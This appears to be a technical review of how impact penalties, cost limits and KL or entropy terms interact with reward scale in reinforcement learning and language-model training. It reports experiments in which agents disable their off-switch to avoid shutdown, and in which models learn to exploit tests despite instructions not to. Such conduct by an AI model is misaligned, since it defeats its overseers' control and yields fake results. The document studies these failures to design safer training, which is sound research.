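R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

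Suppose there are two auxiliary goals. After doing nothing, the agent could still collect 10 on the first and 5 on the second. After pushing a crate, it could collect 4 and 7. The penalty is 6 + 2 = 8 and the scale is 10 + 5 = 15, so the ratio is 0.53. With λ at 0.67, the default in the paper, the penalty term subtracts 0.36 from the agent's reward. If the push earns a task reward of 1, the net reward is 0.64.

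The penalty also counts the improvement on the second goal. Turner and colleagues chose to penalize gains to discourage the agent from avoiding shutdown. An agent that is switched off can't pursue any goal, so disabling its off-switch raises its auxiliary values compared with doing nothing. A penalty on losses alone would not apply to that action.

Dividing by the scale makes the units of the auxiliary rewards irrelevant. If they were all 100 times larger, the penalty would be 800, the scale 1,500 and the ratio still 0.53. The task reward, however, is not divided by the scale. If the push earned 2, its net reward would be 2 − 0.36, which equals 2 × (1 − 0.18), so doubling the task reward has the same effect on behavior as halving λ. Turner and colleagues prove that, in general, multiplying both the task reward and λ by c leaves the best policy unchanged, because it only rescales the whole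 objective. A designer who doubles the task reward to speed up learning but leaves λ unchanged therefore halves the penalty's weight relative to the task reward, weakening the protection against side effects.

In the paper's experiments, reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and ended the episode. The agent could not collect any auxiliary reward after that, so finishing incurred a penalty of λ, leaving a net reward of 1 − λ. When λ was above 1, the agents never ended an episode by reaching the goal. By the same calculation, a goal reward of 2 would raise this threshold to λ = 2.

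### How weak a penalty is too weak

Alexander Turner, the first author of *Conservative Agency*, analyzed the strength of impact penalties in a post under his pen name. TurnTrout (2020), in *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?*, considers an agent that chooses the plan with the highest value of

utility − impact / R.

R is not a reward here but an allowance for impact, and it equals 1/λ. A larger R makes the agent more daring.

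The post illustrates the formula with three jobs. Mowing a lawn pays $20 and takes one hour, a newspaper route pays $45 and takes four hours, and tending a garden pays $15 and takes one hour. Pay represents utility, time represents impact, and an hour is worth 1/R dollars.

| Value of an hour | Mow the lawn | Newspaper route | Tend the garden | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $15 | $25 | $10 | Newspapers |
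| $10 | $10 | $5 | $5 | Mow |
| $25 | −$5 | −$55 | −$10 | Do nothing |

The newspaper route pays $11.25 an hour overall, but it pays only $25 more than mowing and takes three hours longer. That is $8.33 for each extra hour, so the route is the best choice only when an hour is worth less than $8.33. The garden is never the best choice, because mowing pays more for the same time.

Doubling the pay for all three jobs doubles the threshold to $16.67. Someone who values an hour at $10 would then switch from mowing to the newspaper route, even though the route takes just as long and they value their time the same as before.

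A similar comparison explains why an agent simply maximizes utility when the penalty is weak enough. Suppose the highest-utility plan beats the runner-up by a fixed amount of utility. As R grows, impact divided by R shrinks toward zero, so differences in impact eventually count for less than this gap. The agent then picks the highest-utility plan, whatever damage it does. Raising the task reward with λ fixed has the same effect.

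A designer can start with a small R, at which the agent does nothing, and raise it until the agent does something useful. This is safe only if useful plans become optimal well before catastrophic ones do. TurnTrout's buffer theorem gives conditions that guarantee such a gap.

Suppose utility always lies between 0 and 1, and plans with a utility of 0.4 to 0.7 are good enough. These plans have an impact of at most 1, and every catastrophe has an impact of at least 10. The argument has two steps:

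- The plan worth 0.7 beats every plan worth 0.4 or less once R exceeds 1/0.3, or 3.33, because it gains at least 0.3 in utility for at most 1 unit of extra impact.
- A catastrophe has at least 9 more units of impact than a good-enough plan and at most 0.6 more utility. It can't win until R reaches 9/0.6, or 15.

Catastrophic plans can therefore become optimal only when the allowance is at least 4.5 times as large as the one at which good-enough plans become optimal. A designer who starts low and raises R by less than this factor each time cannot skip the safe range. Lowering λ in fixed steps offers no such protection because, as Lindner and colleagues point out, one step can lead straight from inaction to unsafe behavior.

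The guarantee's most demanding assumption is that every catastrophe scores much worse than the useful plans on the impact measure. If one catastrophe scores 1.5, the theorem no longer guarantees a gap.

The theorem also requires utility to be bounded. In a comment on the post, Donald Hobson imagined a plan with an impact of 10⁵⁰ and a utility of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, and argued for a hard constraint on impact instead. TurnTrout replied that utility is bounded between 0 and 1. Without that bound, a catastrophe that scored 1,000 in the example above might become optimal at an R of about 0.009, long before the useful plans.

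The buffer is also relative, so the designer can't use it to choose a starting value for R. If impact were measured in units 100 times as large, the example's impact figures would all be 100 times smaller. Catastrophes could then become optimal once R reached 0.15, so even a starting value of 1 would be unsafe. TurnTrout suggests starting with R equal to the impact of making one paperclip and increasing it by that amount.

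### Tests in small grids

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five grids, each designed around one side effect. They used 30 random auxiliary reward functions and usually set λ to 0.67. One version of AUP compared the auxiliary values immediately after each action, while another also compared them up to nine steps ahead.

| Behavior to avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability | AUP, one step | AUP, looking ahead |
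|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Failed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Bumping into a person | Failed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Disabling the off-switch | Failed | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Rescuing a vase, then putting it back in danger | Passed | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Blocking a pallet on its way to a person | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed |

One-step AUP fails on the off-switch because of how it measures impact. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for each step the agent remains on, and the discount factor is 0.996. If the agent disables the switch now, it can collect 250. If it does nothing now, it can still disable the switch at the next step and collect 249. The measured impact is therefore only 1, although the real choice is between staying on and being shut down.

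A larger coefficient λ did not really solve this problem. The one-step agent left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, and at that level reaching the goal was no longer worthwhile.

Other changes to the measure caused other failures, even with the same λ. The look-ahead agent disabled the switch and blocked the pallet when the baseline was the starting state. It put the vase back on the conveyor belt when the baseline was inaction, and it disabled the switch when the penalty counted only decreases in auxiliary value.

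The random auxiliary goals worked surprisingly well, and five were enough in the crate test. The researchers take this as evidence that the ability to achieve one goal is correlated with the ability to achieve many others.

### SafeLife

SafeLife is a larger test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbors. The agent earns reward for creating or removing certain patterns. Green patterns are irrelevant to the task, but the agent can destroy them just by walking past. Side effects are measured by how much the green patterns are disturbed.

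In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) trained agents with a single auxiliary reward, derived from a compressed version of what the agent sees. They left the scaling term out of the impact penalty, so its strength depends on the size of the auxiliary reward as well as on the penalty coefficient. They raised this coefficient gradually from 0.001 to 0.1 during training. The table compares these agents with agents trained by the same algorithm without the penalty.

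| Task | AUP's reward | AUP's side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, easy | Higher | 28% |
| Remove patterns | Similar | About 75% |
| Create patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Create patterns near random cell generators | 111% | 39% |

In two of the four tasks, the penalized agent earned more reward and caused less damage. A penalty could not improve an optimal agent's task reward. The researchers suggest that the impact penalty may have helped the agent learn the task, much as per-step penalties helped agents explore in the corridor.

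The study also tested a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. This penalty led to less damage than AUP in the second and third tasks, but also less reward. Because the starting state is a poor baseline in an environment that changes by itself, the agent usually earned nothing in the fourth task, where new cells kept appearing at random.

When the researchers raised AUP's final coefficient from 0.1 to 0.5, the agent became more cautious. At higher values, it stopped moving. They used a gradual schedule to try to avoid this, because an agent that faces a large penalty before it learns the task may settle on doing nothing.

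Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* describes wider tests of the side-effect penalty's coefficient on three SafeLife tasks. When agents had to remove patterns, small coefficients made little difference. At about 0.35, performance dropped quickly, and side effects soon fell to nearly zero because the agent had stopped pursuing the task. No intermediate value gave a good compromise, since safety improved only after performance had collapsed.

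When agents had to create patterns, they could earn fairly high rewards or cause few side effects, but not both. Every agent had a negative combined score, so an agent that did nothing would have scored higher. This result depends partly on the scoring formula, which gives at most 75 points for reward and 25 for speed but subtracts 200 times the side effects.

In the navigation task, the agent could reach the exit through fragile green patterns or through yellow ones that soon recovered from any disturbance. Larger coefficients reduced the damage, but it remained substantial at every value tried. No agent reliably learned to take the yellow route.

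### A wrong weight or a wrong measure

If an impact penalty fails, the designer may have chosen the wrong coefficient or the wrong measure of impact. Changing the coefficient can fix only the first problem. Lindner and colleagues illustrate a wrong measure with a chemical plant that is penalized according to the mass of waste it releases, whether or not the waste is toxic.

Suppose that in their example two processes each earn 10. One releases 2 kilograms of toxic waste and the other 5 kilograms of harmless oxygen, so their net rewards are 10 − 2λ and 10 − 5λ. The plant runs the toxic process if λ is below 5 and shuts down if λ is above 5. It never runs the harmless process, just as the worker never tends the garden. Multiplying the task reward by 10 only raises the shutdown point to 50.

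An impact measure can also stop distinguishing between actions. One early idea was to penalize the agent for making the starting state unreachable. The Future of Life Institute gives the example of an agent that has to break eggs to make an omelette. Once the eggs are broken, the agent can't return to the starting state, so further irreversible damage brings no further penalty. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* describes a test in which the starting state was never reachable, so the agent always received the maximum penalty for moving, regardless of how much harm it did.

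The SafeLife results fit this distinction only partly. In the pattern-removal task, tuning the coefficient did not help because the agent went from unsafe behavior to inaction with nothing useful in between. The navigation agents may instead have failed to learn which patterns were fragile. Damage to yellow patterns disappears by itself, so a penalty on lasting change should favor the yellow route. Trying many values of the coefficient can show that it is not the only problem, but not whether the impact measure is bad or the agent failed to learn.

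### Fixed penalties and hard limits

A designer can set a limit on harm instead of choosing a coefficient, and let the agent maximize reward within that limit. This removes the dependence on reward size that a fixed penalty creates. In the jobs example, someone with a limit of two hours mows the lawn, and still does so if the pay for every job doubles, because the limit does not depend on the pay.

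The limit also has a drawback, since it doesn't penalize impact below it. With a limit of four hours, a person would choose a four-hour newspaper route that paid $21 instead of an hour of mowing that paid $20. With a penalty, they would choose the route only if they valued an hour at less than 33 cents. TurnTrout prefers penalties partly because they tend to prevent catastrophes for longer as the allowance grows.

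Training often enforces a limit on the agent's average cost with a penalty. The penalty's coefficient, called a Lagrange multiplier, adjusts to keep the average cost near the limit, as the charge per question did in Rajput and Vogelstein's experiment. If the task reward doubles, the multiplier can double too, which restores the balance between reward and penalty.

In *HASARD*, Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) compared the two approaches on six tasks built with the engine of the video game Doom. The next table shows average costs at the easiest level. Four columns show results with a fixed penalty, which subtracts between 0.1 and 2 from the reward for each unit of cost. The last column shows results with PPOPID, a method that continually adjusts the multiplier to meet a cost limit of about 50 in the first three tasks and about 5 in the others.

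| Source of cost | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | Adjusted multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying too much | 9.1 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 49.8 |
| Standing on lava | 92.2 | 19.1 | 6.0 | 2.1 | 50.5 |
| Falling | 408.4 | 399.1 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 43.9 |
| Picking up harmful items | 50.5 | 23.1 | 6.0 | 0.03 | 4.9 |
| Harming bystanders | 41.3 | 33.2 | 24.6 | 8.6 | 5.0 |
| Injuries from explosions | 13.3 | 10.3 | 6.4 | 0.2 | 5.3 |

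No single coefficient suited every task. At a coefficient of 1, the agent used almost none of its allowance for carrying but harmed bystanders about five times as much as the limit allowed. In the falling task, raising the coefficient from 0.1 to 0.5 changed almost nothing, but raising it to 1 cut the cost by more than 99%.

The right coefficient also depended on difficulty. With a coefficient of 1, the agent that had to avoid harmful items earned a reward of 28.2 at the easiest level but only 0.01 at the next, where it stopped doing the task and incurred almost no cost. With an adjusted multiplier, the reward fell only from 38.2 to 32.9, and the cost stayed near 5.

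The fixed penalty was sometimes better. At the easiest level of the falling task, the agent trained with it earned slightly more reward than PPOPID (237.7 against 231.5) at a much lower cost (0.7 against 43.9). PPOPID's objective gives no incentive to reduce harm far below the limit. Hard limits can cause inaction as well. When Tomilin and colleagues set the limit to zero and made any violation end the episode or bring a severe loss, an agent trained with a simpler adjustable multiplier earned almost nothing in five of the six tasks.

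### Adjusting the penalty after training

The coefficient can also change while a trained agent is in use. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted AUP for language models. Instead of calculating auxiliary values, they had smaller models score each possible action and a safe default. The penalty Δ is the total difference between the two sets of scores, and the system picks the action with the highest utility minus λΔ. After each step, λ changes by

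η × (violation − α),

where α is the violation rate the designer will tolerate and η sets the speed of adjustment. With both at 0.1, a violation raises λ by 0.09 and a step without one lowers it by 0.01. The two balance when one step in ten is a violation.

They tested this on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text games in which players can often gain by behaving unethically. Violation rates came close to the chosen targets, although they slightly exceeded the strictest target in the short runs. With the loosest target, the agent earned about as much reward as an unrestricted agent and committed far fewer violations.

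Reward size still matters before λ has adapted. Overman and Bayati prove that the number of violations can exceed the target by at most (λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1, where λ₀ is the starting coefficient and λ̄ is a value large enough that the agent always chooses the default. If λ₀ is 0, η is 0.1 and λ̄ is 1, the limit is 11 extra violations. Doubling every utility doubles λ̄ and raises the limit to 21. The long-run violation rate stays the same, but more harm can occur while λ adapts. They also warn that controlling an average rate is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes, since a single one may be too many.

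The guarantee requires a harmless default action and accurate reports of violations. It also requires the overseers' scores to differ between the default and every other action. If the overseers score a harmful action the same as the default, Δ is zero and no coefficient can prevent that action.

### Penalties in language-model training

Researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents by testing finished models, as *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes. Recent experiments with penalties during training show that both the task reward and the algorithm matter.

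*RLVP* (2026) describes agents trained with a penalty for forbidden steps but no reward for completing the task. Their success rate fell to zero in every run, because they could easily avoid the penalty by doing nothing useful. The paper recommends keeping the task reward as the main signal and pairing the penalty with credit for meeting the requirements.

A larger penalty can also have little effect. *TAP* (2026) multiplied the penalties for violations by 4 or 8 for agents that could check for danger before acting. Most episodes in risky settings still ended in a violation, and the agents rarely checked first. They had trained with GRPO, whose group normalization removes most of the difference in penalty size, as it did with Xu and colleagues' search penalties. Under a risk-neutral objective without this normalization, a larger penalty would make checking more worthwhile.

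### Objections and replies

Impact penalties usually treat inaction as safe, but a car on a highway will probably crash if its controller does nothing. Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could design a safe default for such tasks, though this is slow and not always possible. Overman and Bayati faced a milder version of this problem in MACHIAVELLI, whose games have no option to do nothing. They used the available action with the fewest violations as the default, which works only if someone can already recognize the violations.

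An agent may also reduce its penalty by undoing its own work, as in the vase test. A stepwise baseline removes this incentive, but it also removes the incentive to undo real side effects. For example, an agent that opens the front door to go shopping should close it so that the wind doesn't knock over a vase. Under a stepwise baseline with look-ahead, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't reduce that penalty.

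Krakovna and colleagues proposed letting the agent undo its effects while rewarding every state in which the task remains complete. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to keep the agent from undoing the task may also be large enough to make it ignore side effects. The reward would also give the agent a reason to avoid shutdown, because the agent keeps receiving it after the task is done. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues reward the agent for remaining able to complete possible future tasks, but they acknowledge that this can encourage it to interfere with other events in its environment.

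In a chaotic environment, even ordinary movements can eventually change the weather. A penalty that counts every change leads to inaction, and a weaker one may fail to prevent serious harm. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without the agent's actions, instead of two particular futures. Small disturbances would then largely average out, but the penalty would still count a large increase in the chance of a hurricane.

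A commenter on *Overcoming clinginess in impact measures* warns that if the impact penalty ignores people's reactions to the agent, the agent has an incentive to bring about its effects through people. If the penalty includes those reactions, the agent has a reason to stop people from reacting freely.

Adding up different kinds of impact also lets the agent trade one for another. *Low impact versus low side effects* gives the extreme example of an AI that takes control of everyone's brains because this brings the rest of the world closer to its baseline. Separate limits on each kind of impact would prevent such trades, but the designer would have to list each harm, which a general penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

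AUP protects the agent's own options, which may differ from what people need. Turner and colleagues reply that the two are often correlated, as AUP's success with random auxiliary goals suggests. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) instead first limits harm to the person in the agent's care, and lets the agent pursue that person's goals only within that limit.

Finally, some large effects are good. *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization* argues that a method should not prevent all high-impact actions, because some situations require them. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a factory controller that discovers a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air, which an impact penalty would discourage. AUP could allow more good effects if it penalized only losses, but the off-switch test shows how that change can cause harm. The designer could instead choose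 auxiliary rewards that reflect which effects people value, but those rewards can be wrong in the same ways as the task reward.

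## Reward size relative to an entropy bonus or KL penalty

An impact penalty depends on what the agent does to the world, while an entropy bonus or KL penalty depends on the policy. As rewards grow relative to an entropy bonus or KL penalty, training concentrates the policy more strongly on whatever scores highest, which may be a correct answer or a rare way of exploiting a mistake in the reward.

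### Why training includes these terms

Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the available actions. It is zero if the policy always takes the same action and highest if every action is equally likely. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), a paper on controlling simulated robots, adds an entropy bonus to the reward so that the agent explores more widely and can keep several nearly equally good ways of doing a task instead of settling on one.

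A language model already writes fluent text before reinforcement learning begins. A KL penalty helps preserve this ability by penalizing divergence from a reference model, usually a copy saved before this training. In training from human feedback, the reward often comes from a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people prefer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives another reason for the penalty: a policy that maximizes only the predicted score may learn to exploit the network's errors.

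For a policy π and a reference policy π_ref, the penalty is a coefficient β multiplied by

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. The KL term is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows as π favors answers that the reference rarely gives. If the reference chooses evenly among n actions, the KL term equals ln n minus the entropy of π. An entropy bonus is therefore a KL penalty with a uniform reference, and the same formula gives the best policy for both.

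### Exponential tilting

The objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y)r(y) − β KL(π‖π_ref).

Consider the policy

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z. If we substitute this for r(y) in the objective, the terms in π_ref cancel and leave

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*).

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses this identity. The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the only optimal policy.

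The reward enters π* only as r/β. Doubling every reward therefore has the same effect as halving β. The coefficient β gives reward a natural unit: each additional β of reward multiplies an answer's odds against another by e, or about 2.7. For any two answers a and b,

π*(a)/π*(b) = π_ref(a)/π_ref(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β).

Suppose β is 0.05 and the reference model gives two answers equally often. The table shows how the optimal split depends on the gap between their rewards.

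| Reward gap | Better answer | Worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 55% | 45% |
| 0.05 | 73% | 27% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.2 | 98% | 2% |
| 1 | Almost 100% | About 1 in 485 million |

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, note that language-model training often uses a β of 0.001. At that setting, a reward gap of just 0.1 makes the better answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other under the optimal policy, which effectively eliminates the lower-scoring answer.

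### When a rare behavior takes over

Suppose the reference model gives one kind of answer a million times less often than another. The two become equally common when exp(gap/β) equals one million, so the reward gap must be β ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8β. With β at 0.05, this is 0.69.

The rare answer could be an exploit, such as a phrase that a flawed reward model scores too highly. In the next table, the exploit scores 0.5 more than ordinary answers before scaling, and ordinary answers all score the same. The designer multiplies every reward by the same number and keeps β at 0.05.

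| Multiplier on all rewards | Reward gap | Exploit's share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.015% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.2% |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 77% |
| 2 | 1 | 99.8% |

The reward model's error is the same in every row relative to its other scores, but doubling the scale takes the exploit from an occasional output to nearly all of the model's output. GX-Chen and colleagues checked a milder version of this switch in a simulation with two high-scoring answers. One earned 0.75, and the other earned 1 but was 6.7 times rarer in the reference. The formula predicts that the rarer answer overtakes the other when β falls below 0.132, and in the simulation this happened between 0.15 and 0.10.

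The result is different if the exploit scores no higher than an honest success. Suppose a test program gives 1 to any code that passes and 0 to the rest. Code that tricks the tests and code that solves the problem get equal rewards, so the ratio between them stays the same as in the reference model, however large the reward. An exploit that was a million times rarer than honest solutions stays that rare. But on a problem so hard that the reference model produces exploits more often than solutions, a large reward eliminates the failures and leaves mostly exploits.

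Training may also never find the optimum. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that a trait cannot spread if none of the sampled outputs shows it. If an exploit appears once in a million answers, a run that samples 100,000 answers from the reference model has about a 10% chance of finding it.

### From robot control to language models

In a task with many steps, an action also affects later rewards, so soft actor-critic replaces r in the same exponential formula with the action's expected future return, including future entropy bonuses. Haarnoja and colleagues fixed the entropy coefficient at 1 and adjusted the reward scale, which they describe as an inverse temperature. The term comes from physics, where particles spread over more energy levels as temperature rises.

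"Soft Actor-Critic" (Haarnoja et al., 2018) reports tests of several reward scales on a simulated four-legged robot. With small rewards, the policy was almost uniformly random and performed poorly. With large rewards, it learned quickly at first but soon became nearly deterministic, stopped exploring and got stuck with mediocre behavior. The best scale varied by task, and the paper reports that reward scale was the only setting that needed tuning.

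*SACn* (2025) describes a later version of the algorithm that automatically adjusts the coefficient to keep entropy above a chosen minimum. The coefficient can therefore offset a change in reward scale, as the adjustable multiplier for limits on harm did.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the KL penalty to control theory in the 2000s and its use in language models to Ziegler and colleagues in 2019. Language-model developers usually leave the reward alone and tune the KL coefficient β. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists coefficients from 0.005 to 0.1 for four models. A coefficient from one project is a poor guide to how strongly another should regularize unless their rewards are on the same scale.

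### Diversity among good answers

If all correct answers earn the same reward, the KL-regularized optimum preserves their original proportions at any β. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Across a range of coefficients, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up outputting only one of the two numbers.

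Most settled on 1, which the starting model preferred. The few that settled on 2 cannot have reached the optimum, where 1 would still be more common. So at least some of the lost variety came from the learning process rather than the objective.

Their remedy raises the reward of each good answer by β times the logarithm of how many times rarer it is than a common good answer. The optimal policy then makes all good answers equally likely, and many of the runs produced 1 and 2 about equally often. If the reward is flawed, the method would also raise the reward of a rare exploit that scored well enough to count as good, so the exploit's rarity would no longer protect against it.

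Another option is to reverse the two policies in the penalty. This forward KL penalty, KL(π_ref‖π), penalizes the agent for abandoning anything the reference model does. With β at 0.05 and two answers that the reference model gives equally often, a reward gap of 0.1 gives the better answer 81% of the probability, and a gap of 1 still leaves the worse answer with 2.4%. The ratio of reward to β still determines the outcome. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that under this penalty, too, one strategy takes nearly all the probability once its reward advantage is large enough relative to β.

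### Controlling sharpening

Training can raise a model's success rate on a single attempt while reducing the range of problems it can solve given many attempts. This effect, called sharpening, occurs when training mainly makes the model more consistent on problems it could already solve. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) show in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* that adjusting reward size separately for each problem can counteract sharpening.

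They start from an objective called pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, this is 1 − (1 − p)^k. They prove that maximizing pass@k with a KL penalty gives the same optimal policy as ordinary training in which the reward for a correct answer is multiplied by

k(1 − p)^(k−1),

where p is the success rate at the optimum. Dividing β by this number instead has the same effect. The multiplier is small for easy problems because another success adds little when the other k − 1 attempts would probably have succeeded anyway. With k = 4, it is 2.9 for a success rate of 10% and 0.004 for a success rate of 90%.

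The next table applies their equations to a hard and an easy problem, with a reward of 1 and β at 0.5.

| Success rate before training | After ordinary training | After training for pass@4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 24% |
| 90% | 98.5% | 90.1% |

Ordinary training raises the success rate by 8.5 percentage points on the easy problem and 6 on the hard one. Training for pass@4 raises it by 23 points on the hard problem but hardly changes it on the easy one, where at least one of four attempts already succeeds 99.99% of the time.

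Matrenok and colleagues estimated each problem's success rate once, from samples of the reference model, and then trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics. On AIME 2026, models trained with k above 1 usually gained less on a single attempt than models trained with k = 1, but they overtook them when allowed more attempts. The pattern was the same whether the researchers adjusted the rewards or β, which supports the claim that the two adjustments are interchangeable.

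### Over-optimization and β

Over-optimization occurs when the measured reward keeps rising while the quality it is supposed to measure falls. Suppose the reward is an answer's rank among the reference model's answers, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. With β at 0.1, the optimal policy draws about 10% of its answers from the reference model's top 1%. With β at 0.01, it draws 63% from that group. A reward model that is accurate on average but wrong about its highest-scoring answers may therefore do little damage when β is 0.1 but a lot when β is 0.01.

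According to *Chasing the Tail* (2025), the coefficient β determines how far the optimal policy moves from the reference, whether or not the reward model is accurate. When the reward model's top scores are inaccurate, the policy can look acceptable while it stays close to the reference, but its quality collapses as it moves further away.

Reward size has no such effect if a system generates N answers and returns the one with the highest score. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) show in *Whether or Where?* that the choice depends only on how the scores rank the answers, so multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change which answer is returned. A larger N can still cause over-optimization. In their model, quality keeps improving with N if scoring errors follow a bell curve, but eventually falls back to average if huge errors are common enough. In their tests on existing sets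 of answers, such failures were rare and occurred only in code generation.

A smaller β can improve the result. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write stories, using a small model as the judge during training and a larger one to measure quality. They used online DPO, which learns from the judge's choice between two stories and also has a coefficient β that ties the policy to a reference. As β fell from 0.1 to 0.002, the best quality rating rose from 357 to 1,122 Elo points, a scale based on head-to-head comparisons, apparently because the stronger penalties had held back useful learning.

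These runs lasted only 260 steps, so quality might have declined later. The smaller judge was trained on the larger judge's labels, so both may miss the same flaws. In a related run with β at 0.02, 94% of the stories at the model's peak rating began with the same line, so a high rating did not mean the stories were varied.

A KL penalty can also be too weak to stop an exploit. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom trained four models on programming problems with tests that the models could exploit. They described the exploits in the prompt but told the models not to use them. Passing the tests earned 4 points, and they tried KL coefficients (β) of 0, 0.005 and 0.02. All four models learned to exploit the tests at most of these settings.

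This is unsurprising given the formula. At β = 0.02, a reward gap of 0.28 is enough to offset a million-to-one difference in starting frequency, and the reward for passing was far larger than that before the training method normalized the rewards. The researchers had also removed the easier problems, so honest solutions were scarce.

The penalty did affect what the models wrote before cheating. With a larger β, one 32-billion-parameter model more often wrote reasoning that described a genuine attempt to solve the problem, then cheated. Golechha and colleagues suspect that the model had memorized the trick. Another possibility is that ordinary-looking reasoning kept most of the text close to the reference model, so only the few words that carried out the trick incurred a KL penalty.

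### Training without a KL penalty

Many developers now omit the KL penalty when a program can check the answers. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) reports that typical KL coefficients (β) fell from 0.04 to 0.001 and then to zero, on the reasoning that a fixed checking rule has no learned reward model to exploit. The paper kept β at 0.05 for long answers with no reference solution. The reward for those answers measured only whether they agreed with one another, so a model could score well by repeating something useless. Because this reward kept rising as β fell, the paper recommends choosing β by accuracy on separate questions.

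When the KL coefficient β is zero, the reference model drops out of the objective and reward scale no longer affects the optimal policy. If correct answers earn a reward of 1 and others earn 0, even a tiny positive β favors keeping correct answers in the same proportions as the reference model. With β at zero, a model that always gives the same correct answer scores as well as one that gives many different correct answers. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* warns that the model may also forget abilities the reward doesn't measure.

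The starting model still influences where training ends up. In an idealized version of training, each step multiplies the probability of every answer by exp(ηr), where η is the step size, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. After T steps, the policy is proportional to

π_ref(y) exp(ηT·r(y)).

This is the exponential formula again, with 1/(ηT) in place of β. Training for twice as long has the same effect as doubling the rewards, and the policy keeps concentrating until training ends. In practice, group normalization can cancel the effect of reward size on these updates.

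*Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) derives a similar result for training that keeps the KL penalty but replaces the reference with the latest model after each round. After m rounds, the policy is the same as after one round with β/m. With β at 0.05, the reward gap that a one-in-a-million exploit needs therefore falls from 0.69 after one round to 0.069 after ten.

When the KL penalty is weak, a small but persistent error in the reward can determine which answers a model learns to give. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) studies training with an unreliable checker. In its theory, a model trained without a KL penalty ends up giving only good answers or only bad ones, depending on which kind the checker favors on average. Any positive penalty coefficient β leaves a mixture. If good and bad answers start out equally common and bad ones earn 0.05 more on average, the policy that maximizes reward minus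 the penalty gives bad answers 73% of the time at β = 0.05 and 99.995% of the time at β = 0.005.

Training without the penalty can go well when the checker is accurate. In course slides on learning from human feedback, Lambert shows a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on about a million episodes with β at zero. Its reward climbed while its distance from the reference model rose and then fluctuated, a pattern he describes as healthy. Matrenok and colleagues also omitted the KL penalty when they trained a model with GRPO to write code. Their adjusted rewards still reduced sharpening, although they assume the penalty in their proofs.

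## How clipping and normalization change the rewards a designer wrote

The formulas so far use rewards as the designer wrote them. Training algorithms often transform these numbers before learning from them, for example by capping each reward or dividing it by a measure of spread. The usual purpose is to keep learning stable, but this can also change how much a success counts relative to a cost or a penalty.

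### Why raw reward size affects learning

Common rescaling leaves the best policy unchanged, but it changes the numbers that a learning algorithm works with. Many algorithms follow a policy gradient, the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters raises the expected return fastest. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, derive the standard formula:

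∇J = E[R × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ)].

A basic policy-gradient algorithm samples episodes and adjusts the probability of each episode's actions in proportion to that episode's return. If every reward is ten times as large, each update is ten times as large, and so are the random differences between updates. A learning rate that suited the original rewards may now change the policy too much after a few lucky episodes.

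Subtracting the average return removes some of this noise. Suppose two equally likely actions lead to returns of 101 and 100. Both returns are positive, so the algorithm reinforces whichever action it samples, and the difference of 1 becomes clear only over many samples. Subtracting the average of 100.5 leaves advantages of +0.5 and −0.5. The expected gradient stays the same, but the updates vary much less.

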